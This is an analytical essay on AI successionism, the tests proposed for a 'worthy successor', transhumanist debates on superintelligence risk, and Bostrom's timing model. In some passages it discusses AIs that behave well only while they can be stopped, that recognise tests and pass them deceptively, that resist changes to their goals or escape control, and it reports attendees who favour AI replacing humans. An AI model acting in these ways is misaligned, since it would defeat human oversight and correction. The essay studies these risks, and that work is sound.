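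Christiano distinguishes between an AI having moral status, so that it would be wrong to make it suffer, and an AI having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. Faggella and Alexander tend not to separate the two. A conscious AI that wanted only paperclips would have moral status, but satisfying its preferences would not be good. An AI that felt nothing might still have preferences worth satisfying if it wanted to create and protect billions of happy beings. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more than its moral status for the long-term future.

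If he is right, the successor itself need not be conscious, though someone in the future must be for that future to be worth much. It then becomes less important to know whether the AI feels anything and more important to know what it would do, which engineers can at least partly study.

Christiano also distrusts the comparison with children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs with companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Developers will be able to make such an AI seem very lovable, and anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy might then look like a monster.

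Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a different condition. Its newsletter makes a case for handing over decisions to AIs that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought. It argues that a world that locked in values close to today's would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. This worry is reasonable, since people in 1700 would have locked in slavery. But an AI that is free to revise its values might drop the ones that protect people. A Forethought reader objected that solving alignment and verifying that the solution will last for ever is difficult, and must be harder still if the AI's values are supposed to change.

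Lawmakers may eventually need a lower standard for deciding when an AI is a person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that the criteria might include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, consciousness or sentience, a robust inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. It does not claim that any existing system meets them. A worthy successor would need to do much better, because being a person doesn't entitle anyone to run the world. But keeping promises would be especially important in a successor, because the remaining humans could not enforce any assurance it gave them.

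### A kind machine that says it is conscious

Suppose that late in 2026 a company proposes to put an AI in charge. The AI says it is conscious, has treated everyone kindly and outperforms humans at every task. The performance claim is the easiest to check, since people can give the AI many tasks and compare the results. There is also a record of its kindness, but only from the time when people could still switch it off.

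An AI's statement that it is conscious is almost worthless as evidence. It learned language from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so it would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. If it had a 95% chance of claiming to be conscious when it was and a 90% chance when it was not, someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that it was conscious should raise that to only about 21% after hearing the claim. A denial would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 11%. But companies can train their systems to give either answer, and a denial would be almost worthless if the company had trained the AI to make it.

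The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a way round this. Engineers would keep an AI from reading anything about consciousness, then see whether it came up by itself with ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. That would be impressive. But this AI has already read about consciousness, and one that had not might be much less capable.

Other researchers look at how the system works and pay less attention to what it says. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out such a method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They work out which features are important in each scientific theory of consciousness, then check whether an AI has them. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Engineers can look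 for a similar broadcasting mechanism in a machine.

The theories disagree about which AIs would be conscious. One counts having a global workspace as evidence that an AI is conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, say that an ordinary digital computer has practically none, whatever program it runs. In 2025 a group of laboratories published tests of these two theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. So researchers have not settled which theory is true even of humans, whom we know to be conscious.

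*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that an AI without a central nervous system can never have feelings, and so can never develop the ethics that a leader of society needs. Every creature that we are confident can feel has a nervous system. This shows how animals come to have feelings, but it doesn't rule out other ways, just as birds' wings didn't show that flying requires feathers.

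Researchers can at least test whether an AI's reports about itself are related to what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of activity that represented a concept in a model, inserted it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model detected an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the model has some ability to monitor its own states, but a system can do that without feeling anything, as we assume a car does when it reports low oil pressure.

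Curiosity is slightly easier to investigate, because people can watch what an AI does when nobody gives it a task. When Anthropic left copies of its Claude model to talk to each other in 2025, the copies nearly always began discussing consciousness and their own existence. This might be a genuine interest, or a slight tendency from training that grew with each reply.

| Condition | What people could check in late 2026 | What they could not |
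|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Whether the AI has features that particular theories consider important | Whether it feels anything, and whether its feelings are pleasant |
| Growing powers and forms of value | Whether it learns new skills and improves itself | What it would eventually become |
| Distinct individuals | Whether copies keep separate memories and pursue separate goals | Whether each copy is a separate subject of experience |
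| Art, science and curiosity | What it makes and investigates when left alone | Whether it would continue once it had to compete for resources |
| Good preferences | What it chooses in tests and in ordinary use | What it would do with a galaxy |
| No use of force | How it behaves while people can stop it | How it would behave when they could not |

The company could therefore show that its AI was extremely capable and had behaved well so far, but not that it was worthy. People might still owe the AI good treatment in case it is conscious. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral status, considers whether the combined interests of AI systems could outweigh those of humans. Even if they did, that would not give the AI a right to govern, just as babies have no such right although their interests count as much as anyone's.

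### Why a mistaken handover is different

If the company's AI turned out to be unworthy, people probably could not take back control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that once someone activates a superintelligence without solving alignment, no one can ever regain control of it or change its goals. Like Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, an AI would have a reason to resist such changes. A kind successor might return control if people asked, but they would need it back when the successor was unkind and would refuse.

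People who decide not to hand over power this year can still do it later. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI is worthy, and that, compared with keeping control, a handover is worth +100 if it is and −100 if it isn't. Handing over now has an expected value of 70 − 30 = 40. Suppose also that a century of research would produce a test that passes every worthy AI and catches half of the unworthy ones, and that the delay reduces the expected value by 1. Waiting then has an expected value of 70 − 15 − 1 = 54.

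The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the better test. If people learned nothing in the century, they would face the same gamble at the end and be worse off for having waited. Progress is not guaranteed. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. So the argument supports waiting only if people use the time to study AI minds, and it weakens if they stop learning.

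Delay should matter especially little to someone who takes Faggella's cosmic perspective. As the universe expands, galaxies move permanently out of reach, but Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that we lose only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe this way each year. A century of waiting would lose one part in 50 million. The risk of another disaster during the delay is more serious. Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 30, and a good successor might have prevented it. If such a catastrophe were as bad as an unworthy successor, the value of waiting in the example would fall from 54 to about 49, which is still better than 40.

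Waiting looks quite different to people who expect to die within the century. They might gain from a handover now, even a risky one, if it cured ageing, but their interests barely count in the cosmic calculation. Waiting also fails if a less careful company builds its own AI in the meantime.

People could try handing over power in stages. They might let the AI manage a city's electricity for ten years, and take the job back if anything went wrong. Each stage would provide evidence, and a mistake would do much less harm. But after a few decades there might be no engineers left who knew how to run the grid, which would make the right to take it back nearly useless. To keep each step reversible, people would have to maintain skills that they no longer seemed to need.

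Alexander adds that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If so, supporters of worthy successors and people who want humanity to stay in charge can agree on what to do next, despite their different long-term goals.

### The New York symposium

Faggella held an event about worthy successors in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, which about 100 people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Sigal Samuel attended another, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and described it in Vox in May 2026.

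Samuel writes that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella told them they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and they applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and told him most people in the room disagreed.

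Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. Only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which have learned from human writing.

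His reasoning would not satisfy any of the tests above. An AI can learn from a library of love letters without loving anyone, and an AI built to make paperclips could have trained on the same letters. The biologist's view has a different problem, because the people the transformation left behind would not have agreed to it. The guests also wanted different things, as some were transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity, and not all of the guests accepted the label "successionist".

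Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her report is good evidence that some people inside leading AI companies hold this view and will say so in private, but much weaker evidence of how many hold it. She could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior the other guests were or whether they make decisions. People who accept an invitation to an event about worthy successors are more likely than their colleagues to find the idea attractive. Attending doesn't imply agreement, though, as Carson's speech shows.

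Her other evidence is about effective accelerationism. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but Altman was boasting about speed and didn't say whether humans should survive. These men plainly like fast technological progress, but they could want that without wanting AI to replace humans.

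A survey of AI company staff that promised anonymity and described specific outcomes would be much better evidence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* is more cautious than Samuel. It says that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum, and mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. It says such a movement might persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals, but doesn't claim that this is happening.

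### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, tried to explain the appeal of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He treats ideas a little like organisms, which spread if they suit their environment, and sets aside whether the ideas are true.

Kulveit expects ideas to spread when they relieve people's discomfort about AI. An engineer may think of herself as a good person and also believe that her work might help to kill everyone. She could resign, persuade herself that the risk is tiny, or come to believe that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. The last belief lets her keep both her job and her good opinion of herself. It can also console people outside the industry, who may feel a milder discomfort at the thought of becoming obsolete.

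He also thinks that successionism can draw on ideas that are already popular. Some disparage humanity, as Sutton did when he told Patel that its record was poor. Others make AIs seem like legitimate heirs, as Hanson's talk of descendants does. Still others present the outcome as inevitable, as e/acc's version of thermodynamics does. Someone who already half believes several of these ideas needs little persuading to accept successionism.

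This is plausible, but Kulveit is arguing about how ideas tend to spread, and he does not measure who holds this one or when they adopted it. If he is right, engineers should tend to become successionists after they start working on advanced AI, rather than being drawn to the work because they already held the belief. The guests Samuel talked to over drinks fit either account. De Garis fits Kulveit's badly, because his belief that artilects mattered more than people caused him distress, including nightmares, and did little to relieve it.

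A complete explanation of why people believe something would not show that it is false. A student may believe in atoms only because she admired her chemistry teacher, but atoms exist. People still have to examine the arguments to find out whether a conscious and kind AI would be a good successor.

If successionism would spread through AI companies whether or not it was true, many clever engineers accepting it is hardly any evidence for it. The same reasoning applies to successionism's opponents. Natural selection would have given humans a strong wish for their own kind to survive whether or not they deserved to, and Carson's belief that AI can remain a tool is also comforting. So anyone who dismisses Faggella because his view makes AI researchers feel better would have to be equally suspicious of their own reasons for wanting humanity to continue.

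## Istvan's reversal and the Humanity+ debate

Kulveit expects people to drift towards beliefs that make them comfortable with AI. Zoltan Istvan, an American writer and politician, moved the other way. He had promoted transhumanism for more than a decade before he came to oppose superintelligence. In January 2026, four of transhumanism's best-known thinkers met online to discuss the same issue and failed to agree.

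### How Istvan changed his mind

The hero of Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013) lives by three rules. A transhumanist must protect his own existence above all else, pursue unlimited power as fast as the first rule allows, and protect value in the universe when this doesn't conflict with the other two. Istvan then founded the Transhumanist Party and ran for president in 2016 to draw attention to its ideas. The *Zoltan Istvan* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists his later affiliations as Libertarian, Republican, independent and, since 2025, Democrat.

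Istvan had long expected superintelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans* reproduces the opening of an article he wrote for Newsweek as a graduate student at Oxford. He introduces the article by saying that people can try to survive "by being respectful to AI", and in the article he cites a survey in which 90% of AI experts expected the singularity within this century. But respect protects people only from an AI that cares how they treat it.

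In 2025 he wrote another article for Newsweek, opposing superintelligence because AI was advancing faster than life extension. Suppose someone expected a cure for ageing in 2040 and superintelligence in 2060. They could hope to be young, and perhaps already enhanced, when superintelligence arrived. If they now expect superintelligence in 2030 and the cure still in 2040, they can expect to be an ordinary ageing human when superintelligence arrives. They could turn against AI without changing their values, and the first rule in Istvan's novel would require them to.

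The same facts could lead someone to the opposite conclusion, since a machine that could speed up research on ageing is more valuable if that research is slow. Istvan therefore also needs to believe that a superintelligence would be more likely to escape control than to deliver the cure. He does believe this. In *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI's Critical Threat to Humanity*, he told BeInCrypto that humanity's greatest challenge is to keep AI beneficial and prevent "a super intelligence that we cannot control". BeInCrypto added a correction saying that he no longer belonged to the Transhumanist Party and that the party was more optimistic about AI.

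### The campaign for governor

Istvan ran for governor of California as a Democrat to warn people about AI. He wanted the United States, China and Russia to agree on limits, though he thought this unlikely, and he wanted companies that replaced workers with robots to help pay for a basic income. He also promised every household a humanoid robot to cook and clean. This didn't contradict his warning, because a household robot need not be superintelligent, but it must have distracted from it.

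Istvan complained to BeInCrypto that "nobody wants to hear a problem that can't be solved". California holds a single primary for all parties, and the top two candidates advance to the general election. The Republican Steve Hilton and the Democrat Xavier Becerra advanced from the primary on 2 June 2026, according to LAist's *Republican Steve Hilton to face Becerra in November in race for governor* (2026), so Istvan's campaign ended before the general election.

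This tells us very little about what voters think of AI. There were sixty candidates, too many for Astral Codex Ten's *The Types Of Candidate You Find In The California Gubernatorial Race* to cover them all, although its author had written about every candidate in earlier elections. Money and an ordinary platform did not guarantee wide support either. A month before the vote, Svitek (2026) reported in *Backed by tech money, a moderate Democrat from Silicon Valley* that the mayor of San Jose had raised $14 million but was still polling in single digits.

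### Bombs and aliens

Istvan compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Both could kill people in countries that had no part in building them, and both give rival governments a reason to agree on limits. But a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, which is why it can deter an enemy. A superintelligence that nobody controls would threaten its owners as much as anyone else. A government that believed Istvan would therefore have less reason to want a superintelligence than a bomb.

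AI is harder to restrain in other ways. Unlike warheads, it may earn money and find new drugs until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A company could also create an uncontrollable AI without realising it, whereas the builders of a bomb know what they have built. The comparison is a good argument for negotiating, but it makes the negotiations look easier than they would be.

He also compares building superintelligence to inviting aliens to Earth. Most people would hesitate to invite a far more intelligent species whose intentions they didn't know, even if it might bring a cure for cancer. The example is useful because it separates two questions, how much the visitors could help us and whether we could make them leave.

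The comparison to aliens exaggerates how little we would know about a superintelligence. Aliens would arrive fully formed, with a history unrelated to ours, while AI learns from human writing. Engineers can test weaker versions first, though Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about how informative those tests are. The comparison is also too mild, because a superintelligence can arrive only if people build it, whereas aliens who could cross space might come uninvited.

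### Istvan's question to Goertzel

In the 2025 article, Istvan reports asking Ben Goertzel whether humans have an evolutionary obligation to create superintelligence. If they did, opposing it because it might kill us would be a kind of selfishness. But evolutionary tendencies, like the physical ones e/acc appeals to, don't determine what people ought to do. For example, people eradicated smallpox, a lineage that natural selection had made very successful, and few people think that was wrong.

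Goertzel's Cosmism doesn't require a duty to build greater minds. Such a duty would apply whether or not people wanted those minds, which would leave little room for the choice he values. He can say that superintelligence would be wonderful without saying that humans have an evolutionary duty to build it.

Istvan and Goertzel also have a more practical disagreement about who should control AI. Istvan told BeInCrypto that "really only billionaires own AI", and that people like Goertzel think a decentralised superintelligence would be more likely to treat us well. Istvan prefers government guardrails. Spreading AI among many owners would help if the danger came from one owner with too much power, because the others could resist, but it would not help if the owners could not control their machines, because having more of them would not make us safer. Which policy is better therefore depends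 partly on whether owners could control a superintelligence, which neither man can yet know.

### The Humanity+ panel

On 9 January 2026, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ held an unmoderated discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Sandberg is a neuroscientist who worked at Oxford for many years. Vita-More, a futurist, organised the event. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) called them "four longtime friends with different views". They had argued about the same subjects on the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was the keenest of them, or nearly the keenest, to build superintelligence.

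Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by a viewer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", presents the discussion as part of a conflict between doomers and transhumanists. Yudkowsky doesn't fit that division, because he wants people to become posthuman. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unofficial summary of the recording, he told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is true of some of their disagreements but not all.

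Yudkowsky said it would end in disaster if people built a superintelligence by any "black box" method, meaning one that produces a system its makers don't understand. When More asked whether this problem was specific to today's language models, Yudkowsky said it was not. He also had little faith that reading an AI's internal states would solve it. He compared this to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

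More found this persuasive as a story but not as a proof. He wondered why several AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people, and why they would not compromise or settle for a good enough result. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as bad for you as an AI with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but won't give you a billion dollars.

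Gates won't kill you for your house either, so the example shows only that complicated goals don't make someone generous. Gates also lives under laws and among people who could stop him. Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI that has no such limits and can use the land and energy that people depend on. If it had neither limits nor concern for us, having many different goals would not protect us, because pursuing any of them could still use up what we need. Whether training will produce AIs like this is a question of fact.

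The Human+ AI Project, which Vita-More runs, makes a criticism similar to More's. It says Yudkowsky's metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems, and present what is possible as inevitable. The complaint about inevitability is a fair criticism of his book's title. But the project assumes that oversight would still work on something much more intelligent than its overseers, which is the point in dispute.

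Max More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because he thought they were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly new. His objection looks weaker now than it did in January, since AI systems kept improving quickly during 2026. In any case, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on language models.

**Good enough safety.** Sandberg thought nobody could prove a messy system perfectly safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might protect people well enough. He called this the Swiss cheese model, because a danger gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous AI in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand.

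The word "independent" matters here. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI is clever enough to recognise every test and behave well until the test is over. Then the chance that it passes all three checks is about 2.1%, and a hundred more checks of the same kind would only lower this to 2%. More layers help if they work in different ways, for example by combining a test of the AI's behaviour with a physical limit on what it can reach.

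Sandberg accepted that the "Swiss cheese" of layered safeguards would fail eventually. Yudkowsky replied that his book was not called "it might maybe possibly kill you", which repeats his conclusion without supporting it. They disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. Companies and volunteers keep computer viruses under control without a central authority, and Sandberg thought AI might fall somewhere between viruses and nuclear weapons. But people can write a better antivirus program after a virus gets through, whereas they might not survive an AI failure. This disagreement is again factual, although how much safety is enough also depends on how much risk people will accept.

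**Deaths from delay.** More is known for the *proactionary principle*, which asks people to count the harm done by forbidding a technology as well as by allowing it. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age, that AGI might prevent this, and that blocking it would therefore lead to deaths. Mindplex calls these deaths the "extinction" of every living person, although the species would continue.

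Yudkowsky would not deny that those deaths are terrible, so he and More may differ only about the odds. But two people who agreed on the odds could still disagree about whether to take the risk. A childless man of 80 might accept a risk that a young mother would refuse, without either being wrong about AI. Bostrom has tried to calculate when such a risk is worth taking.

Vita-More told the others, "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades", but added that they were not aligned with one another. If four friends can't agree, it seems nobody can align an AI with humanity as a whole. She proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to what machines prefer, because relationships go badly when one side insists on everything.

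None of the four friends wanted to kill the others, and that agreement matters a great deal. An AI could share that value without taking sides in human politics. But friends who fall out are roughly equal in strength and live under the same laws, while a superintelligence might impose its own answer to every question people had left open. Alignment is therefore still meaningful when people disagree, but their disagreement is a reason to design an AI that leaves such questions to them.

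Part of this disagreement is over the word "alignment", which Yudkowsky uses for something the builders have to get right and Vita-More uses for a continuing relationship. Another part is about values. Vita-More thinks that an AI's ability to express preferences may be enough to give it moral status, whether or not it is conscious. That seems too generous, since a chess program acts as if it prefers to win and nobody is obliged to let it.

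### Merging and making people smarter

Vita-More also thought that people should merge with AI instead of fearing it. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky was sceptical, while Stellar Moments reports that he had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent. Both accounts can be right, because improving the brain itself is different from connecting it to an AI. If it is connected, somebody still has to make sure the AI is safe.

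Yudkowsky said that many humans start out friendly, and that you can tell whether you have made them smarter. But when a weak AI says the right things, you can't tell whether it will still be on your side once it is far smarter than you. Sandberg has long favoured uploading human brains, and Yudkowsky liked the idea of a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads. They would alter one of the group, watch what happened, and continue in small steps until they were smart enough to solve alignment.

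This plan could work even if an upload is not the same person as the original, because the copies only need to think and behave as the originals would. Its weakness is that friendly people can change when they gain power. A hundred minds that ran much faster than everyone else's could dominate the world, and if one of them went wrong, the others might be the only people able to notice.

Most of the dispute about merging is therefore factual. The panellists disagree about whether the human part would stay in charge and whether a mind keeps its values as it grows. If the human part did not stay in charge, a question of value would remain, because some transhumanists would be content to become a mind in which their old brain played almost no part, while others would regard that as dying.

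### Whether a ban needs an authoritarian state

More's other objection to a halt was political. He argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom. It could count as an existential threat under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because a permanent tyranny might destroy most of humanity's potential without killing anyone.

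How much control a ban needs depends on what inspectors have to find. At present, the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres. In an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, proposals for delaying AGI include chip tracking, limits on the size of training runs, inspections, and an agreement between the United States and China. These measures would burden a few companies and hardly affect anyone's private life.

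Sandberg pointed out that this may not last, because AI is becoming more efficient and needs less equipment. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods and hardware halve this number every year. After ten years about 98 chips would be enough, and after 17 years a single chip would be. Inspectors who began with a few dozen data centres would have to inspect offices and universities too, and eventually people's homes. Governments could slow this down by restricting research on chips and training methods, but then they would be policing what scientists may publish.

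Nobody knows the true rate, but the example suggests that More's objection is weak against a halt of five years and strong against one of fifty. That is a problem for Yudkowsky, who doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years. The first people enhanced by changing the genes of embryos would need about 20 years to grow up. Uploading might take more or less time than that, and nobody has yet uploaded a human brain.

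Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that ignored an agreement. He imagined that the United States and China had agreed on a ban and North Korea broke it. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they were "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". Mindplex says that he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Such a treaty would not require a world government or a police state, but it would coerce countries that had never accepted it. North Korea could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

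Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people realise, including through technical documents that hardly anybody reads. If so, bombing would be less necessary, though treaties give no protection against a government determined to cheat.

Yudkowsky also thinks that pressure for control will grow even without superintelligence. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. This is more a joke than a measurement, but it describes a real worry. If the threshold were 160 today, about 250,000 people would meet it. After 22 and a half years it would be 145, and about 11 million people would meet it. Others on the panel preferred defences such as better vaccines to controls on everybody. Mindplex calls this approach a "technological immune system". Such defences threaten freedom much less, but they have to work faster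 than the attacks.

Some of this disagreement is factual, such as how quickly the amount of equipment AI needs will fall. But people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether a government may inspect private computers to reduce a small risk of extinction, or about who should have the power to decide. A ban that expired after ten years unless governments renewed it would meet part of More's objection, because governments would have to justify the inspections again as they became more intrusive.

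### A study of why people disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether disagreements about AI risk concern predictions more than values. They studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often discuss AI, from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models broke each guest's opinions down into a conclusion and the claims that supported it, and a third model compared the results and made the final decision. The models sorted the claims into present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They also filled in unstated claims that a guest's argument needed.

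The researchers then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching one speaker's optimistic conclusion about existential risk with another speaker's pessimistic one. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers used the models to look for *root* disagreements in those pairs, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each kind of claim was at the root with how often it would have been if disagreements were proportional to the number of claims of each kind.

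| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AIs could help people recover from a disaster. Sandberg and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same things.

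The result supports Yudkowsky's remark about the panel, but it should be treated with caution. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments properly, not whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly. Values are also the easiest thing to miss, because speakers often leave them unstated. The models supplied more than 40% of the value claims in the study. Koçak and colleagues answer that an earlier project, in which opposing experts talked to each other for months, also found that the experts differed mainly about causes and forecasts.

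The guests were mostly arguing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which is a different question from whether it would matter if AI replaced us. The study's debate about AI companions may be a better guide to that second question, since about a third of the disagreements there were about values. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a person. People who argue about artificial successors often disagree in this way, because they can accept the same description of a future full of happy machines and still differ about whether it counts as a success. However, the sample on companions was small, and the higher share of value disagreements was not statistically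 significant.

Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity. Evidence can change someone's mind about how fast AI will improve, but it is less likely to once they have taken a side. *An extropian festival* gives a small example, since its author calls himself "firmly and unapologetically" pro-AI before he explains why Yudkowsky failed to persuade him.

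### The technoprogressive position

Some transhumanists, who call themselves *technoprogressives*, support human enhancement but want society to control the dangers of new technology first. The sociologist James Hughes, who co-founded the think tank IEET with Bostrom, is one of the best known. In 2014 a group of them issued a Technoprogressive Declaration, which holds that emerging technologies could make the world dramatically better or worse, and that people need democracy as well as technical progress. The group wants governments to fund research on ageing and make the results available to everyone.

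Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* criticises people who assume from one transhumanist's opinion that they know what all the others think. The technoprogressives are a good reason to avoid this assumption. They share More's wish to defeat ageing, but More comes from a libertarian tradition that distrusts the state, while they want the state to regulate new technologies and share out the benefits. This political disagreement would remain even if both sides made identical predictions about AI.

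Their position answers Istvan's complaint more directly than a ban alone would. If AI is moving too fast and life extension too slowly, governments can restrain AI and spend more on life extension. Much of the work on ageing does not need AGI. Scientists can test drugs on animals, run trials in people and use AI systems built for narrow tasks, such as predicting protein shapes. People would also lose less by waiting for a safer AGI if a treatment kept them healthy for an extra 20 years.

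The difficulty is knowing when the risks are under control. If nobody says in advance what evidence would be enough, cautious officials can always ask for more, and "safety first" becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for. If companies decide, they may declare the problem solved as soon as a product is ready. Technoprogressives would leave the decision to democratic governments, but voters in one country can't consent for people in another, and a government that fears losing a race may relax its standards when they matter most. Research on ageing may also achieve little without AGI, in which case people who are already old would lose the most by waiting.

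## Bostrom's calculation of when to build

About a month after Max More argued at the Humanity+ panel that blocking AGI would lead to deaths, Nick Bostrom quantified the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades.

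He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps several months to live. Surgery might kill them, but if it succeeds they will have many more years in better health. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation, and whether to wait in case a better surgeon becomes available.

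### The simplest case

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

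If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, people could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would be 67% if those lives were also twice as good as present ones. In general, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after.

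Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. When a reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought he did, he replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year of research would lower it to 18%. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. If 1% of people die during that year, a typical person's chance of living to see a good outcome rises from 80% to 0.99 × 82%, or 81.2%, so waiting is worthwhile. If 2.5% die instead, the chance falls slightly, to 79.95%.

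So people should wait as long as each year's proportional gain in the chance of a good outcome is larger than the share of people who die that year. (This ignores the small value of living through the extra year.) The gain normally shrinks over time. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, it is 8.6% after eight years. The proportional gain from another year would then be only 0.9%, so with a death rate of 1% people should stop waiting.

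Bostrom uses a continuous version of this rule. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, this gives about eight months.

The best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, because most of the reduction comes early. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but rather slowly.

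The model can also produce alarming results. If the risk is 95% and research makes no progress, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately, because waiting would not lower the risk and a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more than 40 years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

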